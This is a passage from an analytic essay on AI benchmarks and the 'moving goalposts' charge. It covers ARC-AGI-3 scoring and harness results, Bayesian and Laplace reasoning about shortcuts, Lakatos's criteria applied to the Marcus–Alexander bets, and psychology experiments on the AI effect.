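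ARC Prize had decided to leave the old format well before anyone beat version 2. Its December 2024 post already mentions work on a third version that "departs completely" from that format. In 2019 Chollet had suggested interactive tasks, as well as unfamiliar games in which the score would depend on how much experience a machine needed. Version 3 resembles both suggestions, and it fits his definition of intelligence better than the static puzzles do.

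The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the machine took, then square the result. If the person took 10 actions and the machine took 20, the machine scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it took 40, it scores about 6%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third. To save money, the organisers stop a machine once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the typical successful person did.

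At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% and the other leading models scored less. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. The scoring gives very little credit for slow progress, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model achieved nothing. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, just within the limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or less than 0.3%.

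The organisers had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. They call these games "easy for humans", which is generous if eight out of ten people may have given up. The baseline also leaves out anyone who didn't finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but some gap between the average tester and the baseline follows from how the organisers chose the games.

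The organisers explained what a result would mean while every model was still scoring under 1%. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, the game developer Lukas Donkers says that saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean we have AGI, but that while it stands unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, argues that we don't have AGI because people can solve these problems and AI can't, and he calls this claim falsifiable. Both treat solving the benchmark as necessary for AGI.

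### The two Astra scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the semi-private games, which outside companies can reach only through a controlled connection. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and these two differed in what the model could remember.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes in its visible replies and loses its private reasoning after every move. With the provider adapter, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, the private reasoning carries over from move to move, and the model condenses the history when it grows too long. The standard score shows how well a model plays with the same bare interface as other models, and the adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory its developer designed for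 it.

The organisers at first refused to use any harness that might help a model. They had good reason, because a harness can contain a person's ideas about how to play. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Kamradt told Push to Talk that anything a company offers to all its customers behind the model's public interface is general enough to count, but special instructions in front of that interface are not.

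In July, OpenAI objected that the official set-up was discarding its models' reasoning and, in long games, their earliest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and condensing, two settings it already used in ChatGPT. Neither setting contains advice about puzzles, so by Kamradt's own rule they should count.

The adapter also gives the fairer comparison with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. To match the standard harness, the organisers would have had to wipe each person's memory after every move and leave them with their notes. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, since their adapters differ.

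Astra's other scores also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% using the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness. With the standard harness, it did better at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), likely because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

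Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months earlier. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The like-for-like increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

The table gives the main results in order. Scores on different versions aren't comparable.

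| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | 2 | About 3% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.8% (standard) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.7% (standard), 99.9% (adapter) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 70.3% (standard), 100% (adapter) |

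By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on version 3, just behind GPT-6.2. The best models scored 98.5% on version 1 and between 93% and 96% on version 2. The version 3 column mixes harnesses, so a reader who compares its rows can easily repeat TNW's mistake. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% on the standard harness.

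### Where the organisers' forecasts failed

The paper on version 3 says that a machine beats the benchmark when it matches human action efficiency on games it sees for the first time. Astra did better than that with the adapter. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize says that before the launch it expected action efficiency to keep separating machines from people, because a machine that solved a game would probably need much more exploration than a person. It now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize states the failed hypothesis plainly in its report, next to the result that refuted it.

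Action efficiency counts only moves in the game, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Cost matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but it isn't part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Action efficiency also ignores experience before the test, which is a more serious omission. By his definition, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games should get less credit than a person who had never seen one, but the move count doesn't show whether it had practised. The unfamiliar private games reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

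Donkers, speaking for himself, made a bolder forecast in the spring. He thought that only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would saturate the benchmark, that its success probably wouldn't come from the transformer design behind today's language models, and that no big lab would do it by spending money and computing power. A big lab saturated it within six months, and two more followed. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra to show exactly how it works, so someone could still insist that it must contain a new paradigm, but the only evidence would be Donkers's claim that one was necessary. Chollet expected saturation in about a year, which was closer but still too cautious.

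These were forecasts about when and how machines would succeed, so getting them wrong isn't moving the goalposts, just as McDermott's mistake about chess wasn't. But if the benchmark's designers thought that language models mainly recombine what they have memorised, and built the test to expose this, and such models then passed it, the designers should now be less sure of their theory.

### Did the goalposts move?

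The record mostly doesn't support the charge that ARC Prize moved the goalposts, though the charge is easy to make. After each success, ARC Prize announced that there was still no AGI and that a harder test was on its way, and its paper even calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". But the organisers had begun each replacement before machines beat the previous version, and their reason for version 3 had been in print since 2019. They also said repeatedly, before the results, that passing wouldn't prove AGI.

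They also accepted the results. Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change" on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and ARC Prize wrote that the model "clears this bar". Someone showing the AI effect would have said that the games never needed intelligence. Marcus (2026) was also consistent. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a reply to people who had declared the model AGI, called its success impressive but, "despite the name of the task", no proof of AGI.

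Until September, Kamradt could argue that machines' failure on version 3 showed we didn't have AGI. He can't argue that any more given the adapter results, and anyone who still thinks we don't have AGI needs other evidence. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which no model has yet mastered. Falling back on that would be a weak argument, because a person whose memory vanished after every move might not succeed either.

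Chollet has kept the same criterion for AGI as the tests have changed. In the post about o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a sensible way to link one version to the next, but it's difficult to apply because a designer who fails to find such a task can always keep looking. Designers who search for tasks that current models fail will also find a gap partly because they searched for one. How hard they have to look and how long each test lasts are therefore worth tracking. Version 1 lasted five years before o3's result. Scores on version 2 reached 92.5% in about sixteen months, and version 3 lasted less than six months even though a studio with eleven game developers had built it.

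A critic could argue that all three versions share a narrow idea of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark tied so tightly to abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for them instead of general intelligence. The leaderboard gives this some support. One smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3. Whether the static puzzles left out something important or the model's harness held it back, its high scores on the puzzles were a poor guide to its performance on version 3's games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that someone should establish how well scores predict success at real tasks. The organisers point out that progress on their benchmarks coincided with the rise of reasoning models and coding agents, which is encouraging but falls well short of the statistical study he had in mind.

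### Open-ended innovation and ordinary people

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. The organisers had given a similar reason before Astra, when the *ARC-AGI-3* paper said in the spring that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. But the invention gap isn't one of the flaws that Chollet listed in 2019, so the fourth version's link to the original definition is weaker than the third's was.

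The new test risks dropping the series' unifying rule that ordinary people can solve the problems. Ordinary people can learn an unfamiliar game in twenty minutes, but hardly any of them will ever shift a scientific paradigm. If the fourth version requires inventions at that level, a machine's failure will no longer reveal an ability that people have and machines lack, because nearly everyone would fail too. Such a test could still be useful for judging how much research AI can do on its own, but the organisers couldn't use it to support Kamradt's old claim that people can do these problems and AI can't.

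They don't have to choose such tasks. People often invent things on a small scale, as when they make up a game for a bored child or prop a door open with whatever is lying around. If untrained testers can do the new tasks, the rule still holds and the fourth version would be a fair successor to the third. Scoring would be harder, though, because a program can check whether a player has finished a level, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and any good. The organisers would need to publish how they judge this, and how many untrained people succeed, before any machine succeeds.

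## Working out how far belief should change

A critic who finds a shortcut has shown that an earlier pass was weaker evidence of ability than it seemed, but not how much weaker. People tend to treat a pass as either proof of the ability or no evidence at all. Some arithmetic helps, even with made-up numbers, because it shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change the probability someone gives to a claim. It combines how likely the claim seemed before the evidence with how much more or less often such evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. A pass on a test should greatly raise belief that a system has an ability if systems with the ability pass far more often than systems without it, but should not change that belief if both kinds pass equally often.

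### A pass, a shortcut and a second pass

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that you think there is a 10% chance that a new system has some broad ability, such as common sense. You expect that a system with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that a system without it would pass 5% of the time.

Among 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would have the ability, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 that lack it, 45 would pass. So 90 of the 135 passes would come from systems with the ability, and a pass should raise your belief that this one has it from 10% to 67%.

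Then researchers find a shortcut, as they did with the Winograd schemas, that lets 60% of the systems without the ability pass. That means 540 of the 900 pass, so only 90 of the 630 passes come from systems with the ability. Your belief that a passing system has the ability should fall to 14%.

Finally, the system passes a different test without the shortcut. Systems with the ability pass this test 80% of the time and those without it pass 10% of the time, which brings belief back up to 57%.

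| Evidence so far | Systems with the ability | Systems without it | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A pass, no shortcut known | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| The same pass, shortcut known | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| That pass and one on the second test | 72 | 54 | 57% |

Finding the shortcut removes about 52 of the 57 percentage points that the pass had added. Belief stays slightly above 10% because systems with the ability are still more likely to pass. A critic who returns to 10% after the shortcut is found makes only a small mistake. Staying at 14% after the second pass on the grounds that "we already know these systems cheat" is a much bigger mistake. A shortcut in one test is a reason to look for shortcuts in the next, but not to ignore the next test's result if nobody finds any.

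The second pass changes belief this much only if the tests have different weaknesses. If the systems that cheated on the first test could also cheat on the second, and passed it 80% of the time, belief would be 14% after the second pass.

Discovering a shortcut weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a pass. A system that failed the first test had about a 1% chance of having the ability before anyone knew about the shortcut, and about a 3% chance afterwards. Passing a test can therefore become poor evidence for an ability while failing it remains good evidence against it, which is roughly the position of someone who says that passing was only ever necessary for having the ability.

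A critic often only suspects a shortcut. If you think there is a 50% chance the critic is right, you should put the pass rate for systems that lack the ability at 32.5%, halfway between 5% and 60%. A pass then raises belief to 24%.

Two people can also agree about all the pass rates and still disagree about the system. After a pass with no known shortcut, someone who started at 1% should be at 15%, and someone who started at 50% should be at 95%. Neither has moved the goalposts. Someone who started at exactly zero will stay there after any number of passes, so it would be misleading for them to propose a test that would change their mind.

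Real pass rates are hard to get. Researchers can learn something about systems without the ability by testing a few, as Jones and Bergen did when they included ELIZA in their Turing test. But it is easy to mistake one system's score for a pass rate. When a language model got 40% of Winograd pairs right with the nouns deleted, that was the share of questions one model got right, not the share of systems that would pass. The pass rate for machines that do have common sense is even harder to get, because people don't agree on which machines have it.

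### Revisions that predict and revisions that protect

Disputes about AI usually involve many tests, and a revision that seems reasonable by itself can seem less so when it is the fifth in a row. In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues criticise hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

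The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, offered a way to tell dogma from ordinary scientific revision. He thought we should judge a whole series of theories, each a repair of the last, instead of any single theory. A series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos calls a series that fails either condition degenerating.

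The discovery of Neptune is the usual example of a good repair, and *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay that applies Lakatos to AI, uses it. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet had to be, and Johann Galle found it there. Lakatos's own example of a bad series was Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that Marxists had predicted the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they explained why only afterwards, and in Lakatos's view they never successfully predicted anything surprising.

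Lakatos rejects repairing a theory by "linguistic" reinterpretation, which removes a contradiction by changing what a word covers and leaves the theory with less content. This is very close to the AI effect. Suppose someone believes that chess needs intelligence and that machines have none. When a machine wins at chess, they can save the second belief by deciding that chess doesn't need intelligence after all. This new view may be true, as the earlier discussion of Hofstadter showed, but by Lakatos's standard it isn't progress until it leads to a prediction, such as which other games the same method will win.

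Supporters of AI can make the same kind of repair. Marcus and two colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI so that existing models qualify. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that nobody has shown that machines have this. If they are right about the original meaning, loosening the definition made it easier to defend the claim that AGI has arrived.

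### The argument over Marcus's examples

A long-running argument between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander shows how Lakatos's test applies to real critics. In January 2020, Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got wrong. When told that two trophies were on a table and one more was added, it gave the total as five. That August, he and Ernest Davis published new examples of GPT-3's mistakes.

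Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, tried nine of the old prompts and six of the newer ones on an updated GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it four and a half out of six on the newer ones. He described a cycle in which critics say some trivial task needs true intelligence, a bigger model does the task, and the critics find a slightly less trivial one. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 got all fifteen right. Some commenters suspected the prompts had been in its training data, though one who reworded a couple of them found that GPT-4 did just as well.

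This looks like the retreat Chen and colleagues complain about, but Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that only the examples had changed. His goalposts were general kinds of reasoning, such as physical and social, which he and Davis had set out in a 2019 book that went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older model got wrong, a method that can detect improvement but not backsliding.

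If his account of the book is right, Marcus didn't move the goalposts. He does less well on Lakatos's test. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. A prediction both sides make can't decide between them. In a similar example from Lakatos, someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will be white hasn't predicted anything new.

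Marcus could have predicted how often GPT-4 would fail, or named a kind of problem on which bigger models would do no better. A commenter on the GPT-4 post pointed out that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep struggling with. Marcus did say he could retire if language models by themselves stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he didn't say how to measure that.

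Vitor, one of Alexander's readers, made a riskier prediction. In June 2022 image generators often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Vitor thought that avoiding such mistakes required "an actual internal world model", which systems like these lacked, and bet $100 that image generators would still fail three years later. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms. The best model of June 2025 would make ten images for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if at least one image was completely right for three of the five. Alexander announced victory after three months, but professional graders accepted only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted two. By June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right on its first try.

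Vitor's claim led to a prediction that other people doubted, as a hypothesis about a barrier should, but the prediction turned out to be wrong. He could still believe that the models lack a world model if he gave up the idea that these five pictures require one. Otherwise, he would have to accept that GPT-4o has one.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that the general problem of building wholes out of parts had been solved. Alexander's own post gives this view some support. In it, he admits that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, and suggests that the model was like a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

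That suggestion is a repair too, and it protects Alexander's view that understanding is just deeper pattern-matching. But he also predicted that the problem will go away once models can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. If models that do this still muddle long prompts, he was wrong about the cause.

The results of Lakatos's test are only provisional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a degenerating line of research can recover, and Lakatos wrote that confirming a prediction may take an indefinite time. A critic whose predictions have failed for five years may still be right later, but for now the failures give others less reason to rely on that critic's claims about what machines can't do.

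### Learning what a pass leaves out

Many people who revise their criteria say that they learned something about intelligence from a machine's success and aren't protecting anything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) defends this position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He says AI developers had since overcome what he and others thought were the main obstacles to AGI (general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning). Yet machines still couldn't fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, his rough definition of AGI. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and work than he had realised.

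A commenter on the GPT-4 post gives another reason to allow such revisions. The question is whether a machine is as flexible as a person, though the complaint about moving goalposts treats AGI as a prize that critics unfairly withhold. Nobody has an exact account of human flexibility. As long as people keep finding important human abilities that a model lacks, they can reasonably say it isn't AGI yet, even if they couldn't have listed those abilities beforehand.

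*Summits and Goalposts* compares AI to the dye that doctors use to make organs show up on a scan. It gives the example of a seminar on whether chatbots can be friends, where a student who had made friends online realised that they had always assumed they would meet if one of them happened to be nearby. Nobody had thought to mention this assumption until there were chatbots, which can't meet anyone.

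The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing about GPT-3, argues that scientists shouldn't commit permanently to one test, because they need more sensitive tests as they learn more. He saw the failures that Marcus and Davis collected as evidence about whether people use language the way GPT-3 does. He also had evidence that didn't depend on failures. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he puts at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get fairly good at language in three years. That difference would remain even if a model made no mistakes. It would be unfair to accuse Pinker of retreating if he pointed this out after GPT-4, because his question was about how people work.

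Patel's version is harder to assess because his evidence came partly from sales. He argues that if models were as capable as human workers, companies would be paying trillions of dollars a year for them. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think profit is at most a possible result of general intelligence, and new technology can take a long time to spread even if it works. Patel answers that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and a machine that could read all of a company's files in minutes should fit in even more easily. This is a good reply to the claim that companies are merely slow to adopt models. But immigrants also have bodies and legal rights, and low sales don't show which mental ability the models are missing, if any.

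His revision does lead to predictions. He says the missing ability is continual learning, the capacity to keep picking up skills on the job. He expects that by 2030 AI developers will have made significant progress on it and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars from their models, but the models won't have automated all knowledge work. These predictions could turn out to be false, so the revision is at least theoretically progressive by Lakatos's standard.

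Patel candidly adds that in 2030 he will probably say that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". But anyone who expects to drop a criterion once machines meet it should stop treating it as sufficient now. Patel can therefore consistently say that AGI requires continual learning, but not that continual learning is the last thing missing.

### What a run of failures is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate the chance of success from a short record. The estimate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. This formula follows from Bayes' rule if every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start.

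Suppose that five times somebody said that doing a certain task would prove intelligence, a machine did it, and a closer look showed that it hadn't proved intelligence. With no successes in five trials, the chance that the next proposed proof is sound is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or one in seven. (The match with the 14% in the shortcut example is a coincidence.) With only the three obstacles on Patel's list, the chance that the next obstacle is the last would be one in five.

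People may also have said that machines would never manage these same five tasks. If machines have now managed all five, the chance that they will never manage the next task described this way is also about one in seven. Critics tend to remember that earlier tasks failed as proof of intelligence, while supporters of AI remember the predictions that machines would never manage them. Someone who takes both records seriously should expect that machines will manage the next task and that this won't settle whether they are intelligent.

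A one-in-seven chance is still worth taking seriously. By the same rule, the chance that the next five barriers all fall is 6/11, or about 55%, so there is about a 45% chance that at least one holds.

These figures depend on the rule's assumptions, several of which are doubtful. The rule treats the trials as alike, like tosses of the same bent coin. But designers learn from tests that failed, so a new test may be better than the old ones, and a machine built in a new way may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood what makes it rise should be far more confident. Likewise, if researchers have examined a particular test closely, their findings should count for more than the record of other tests.

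The answer also depends on how one divides the record into trials. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* gives the example of seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a decade. If they count that decade as one trial, the rule gives a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If they count it as ten one-year trials, the same observations give a 48% chance.

Marcus's prompts show how much this matters for AI. If each of the fifteen that GPT-4 solved was a separate barrier, the rule gives the next barrier a one in seventeen chance of holding. If all fifteen were part of a single barrier, common sense, the chance is one in three. Marcus would say that no barrier had fallen, since he cared about kinds of reasoning and not particular prompts. With no trials, the chance is one in two.

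The record of fallen barriers is also biased. Someone who says that machines will never do a task can be proved wrong at any time, but there is no date on which they will be proved right. A list of settled cases will therefore contain only failed predictions, even if half of all supposed barriers are real. A deadline allows a prediction to be settled either way. Vitor would have won his bet if the models of June 2025 had been no better than those of January 2024.

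The record of failed proofs has a different weakness, because calling a proof a failure assumes that the machine that passed wasn't intelligent. Hardly anyone disputes that assumption about Deep Blue, and two of the Winograd challenge's creators have said they were wrong about what it would show. But people do dispute whether current language models are intelligent. Chen and colleagues wouldn't count an olympiad medal as a failed proof, so a critic can't cite it as one when arguing against them.

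### Small updates that add up

Laplace's rule is most useful for supplying a starting point for Bayes' rule. Suppose nobody has looked for shortcuts in the imaginary test from the beginning. If the test has one chance in seven of being as good as its designers believe, and six in seven of containing a shortcut like the one described, systems without the ability will pass about 52% of the time on average. A pass should then raise belief from 10% to 16%, rather than to 67%.

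A critic can therefore reasonably discount a new result before finding anything wrong with the test. But they should discount results on their own tests just as much, and stop discounting a result if a serious search for shortcuts finds none.

Small increases also add up. With these figures, passes on four unrelated tests would raise belief from 10% to about 50%. A critic who discounts each pass and then goes back to 10% before the next will never reach 50%, however many tests machines pass. Someone can make this mistake while judging every test fairly, and it may be what Chen and colleagues have in mind when they complain of retreat. Johnson says that they rely on accumulating evidence instead of one decisive test, and the arithmetic supports that approach.

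The four tests have to be unrelated, which is hard to establish for benchmarks. If developers trained a model on material resembling all four, the same shortcut could explain every pass, and the four passes together would be little more evidence than one. A critic who believes this should be able to name a fifth test, unlike that material, on which the model will do badly.

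## Weighing motives, and what the experiments on the AI effect show

A critic who discounts every new result and then starts again from the same low number may only be making an arithmetic mistake, but many people suspect wounded pride. Tesler and McCorduck both thought that people dismiss what machines do because it threatens their idea of themselves. Turing had pointed out that learning how a machine works can be enough to remove the impression of intelligence, so the claim about pride needs its own evidence. Psychologists have looked for that evidence in recent years, and their findings are more limited than the popular account.

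### How a rival could change what people value

Most of the experiments start from social identity theory, which psychologists developed to explain relations between groups of people. According to the theory, people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to and want their own group to be clearly different from others. Psychologists call it a distinctiveness threat when another group becomes too similar.

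In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe three ways people can respond when another group does better than their own: they can join that group, compete with it, or change their minds about which qualities matter. Psychologists call the third response social creativity. For example, pupils whose football team keeps losing to a neighbouring school might decide that their orchestra matters more. People can't stop being human and have little hope of beating machines at chess again, so researchers expect them to respond with social creativity.

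People also have to see machines as a group worth comparing themselves with. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, say this requires the groups to be similar and close. For example, fans compare Berkeley's football team with Stanford's, but not with Stanford's baseball team.

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020) applied the theory after an AI system beat a human champion at the board game Go. A preliminary study found that the defeat threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In later studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to treat qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, and tended to rate humans above machines on these qualities.

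### What Santoro and Monin found

The best-known experiments are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, whose paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they had noticed that conversations about AI's victories at Go drifted towards what AI couldn't yet do. They drew up a list of 20 human attributes, half of which they thought people shared with AI.

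| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
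| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the division, they asked roughly 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did.

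The remaining studies tested other explanations, such as participants just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, Santoro and Monin left out the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the effect still appeared.

They had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential after reading about AI, but this didn't happen. Santoro told Simmons that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

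These experiments support the popular claim that people start valuing what machines can't do, but not the claim that they stop valuing what machines can do. Simmons writes that people's sense of human nature "narrowed", which is the wrong word if some attributes became more essential and none became less so. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin compare their finding to the way calculators made mental algebra "irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence". In that example, people stop valuing a skill because machines have it, which their results don't show.

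Santoro and Monin call their finding the AI effect, but that term usually refers to people deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence once a machine can do it. Their questions were about being human rather than about intelligence. Their results fit Tesler's idea that people protect their sense of human uniqueness, but they don't show that doing so leads people to deny that machines are intelligent.

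The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether the effect will survive daily use of such tools. Some attributes the study treated as distinctively human may now be ones people share with AI. Jones and Bergen's judges often asked about feelings and humour, and most still took GPT-4.5 for the human.

### An experiment that found downgrading

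Xu and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants and concluded that people play down what machines can do. They studied agency, the capacity to think and act, including the ability to plan and communicate. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had scored highly for agency, another read that robots were still primitive, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a third read nothing.

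Participants then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The average rating was 4.65 for people who had read about capable robots, 5.20 for people who had read about primitive ones, and 5.01 for people who had read nothing. The first two groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. In the second experiment, ratings of the capacity to feel hardly changed.

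These results are hard to interpret because each rating covers both humans and robots. Someone who learns that robots can now plan may decide that planning has become more essential for robots and move their rating towards the robot end of the scale, without thinking planning any less essential for humans. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no downgrading, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

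Xu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the discrepancy. They say that earlier studies used abilities that people have long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so participants probably rated those abilities low whatever they had read. This is plausible for those two abilities. But Santoro and Monin's list also included logic, language and communication, and Xu and colleagues also used communication.

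Their evidence that threat causes the change is weaker. They measured threat by asking people how much they agreed with statements, for example that robots' development "blurs the boundaries between humans and machines". People who had just read that robots think much like humans had a reason to agree, whether or not the idea bothered them. Even on this generous measure, threat accounted for only about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment.

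The third experiment was meant to change the threat directly. Some participants read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency. Others read that it wasn't enough, because the mechanisms behind the behaviour were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency 0.21 points lower. But the second text contained an argument, much like Block's about the machine that looks up its answers, and some readers may have found it convincing.

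### Art with an AI label

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, that kept the artwork the same and changed only what people believed about its origin. People liked an artwork less when it had an AI label, because they found it less creative and so felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who considered creativity unique to humans. Millet and colleagues conclude that rating AI art lower "appears to serve a shaken anthropocentric worldview".

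The picture was the same, so the results clearly show bias, but the motive is less clear. Someone who believes that only humans can be creative has to call a machine's picture less creative, just as Searle, given his theory, had to deny that Deep Blue had a mind. Such people may be consistently applying a view they have always held. Pride might explain why they hold it, but the belief would be linked to low ratings in the same way if they held it for another reason.

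Other researchers have measured threat alongside appreciation. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed AI-generated art to two groups of American participants. They told one group that an AI had made it and the other that it was by Mika J. Baker, an invented artist. A third group saw no art. The experiment had 470 participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

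The AI label lowered appreciation, as in the earlier work. But it did not significantly affect whether people saw AI as a threat to human identity or to their livelihoods, or how much of a mind they thought AI had. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. People can evidently rate art lower when it is labeled as AI-made without feeling measurably more threatened by AI, though they may have felt threatened before the experiment began.

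Malecki and colleagues also cite two studies by another team in which art and music attributed to AI did make people see AI as more of a threat to human identity. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes experiments in which listeners who believed an AI had composed the music enjoyed it less and showed less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of threat. According to the review, that interpretation may not hold for other music, settings or listeners. Concentrating can also reduce parasympathetic activity.

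### Changed criteria for human art

An experiment with labels shows how people judge a work but not whether their standards have changed. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* studies those standards in judgments of human-made art. Its observational part covers discussions in Reddit's art forums and critical reviews on Artnet, an art website. After the release of ChatGPT, the forum posters and reviewers gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI.

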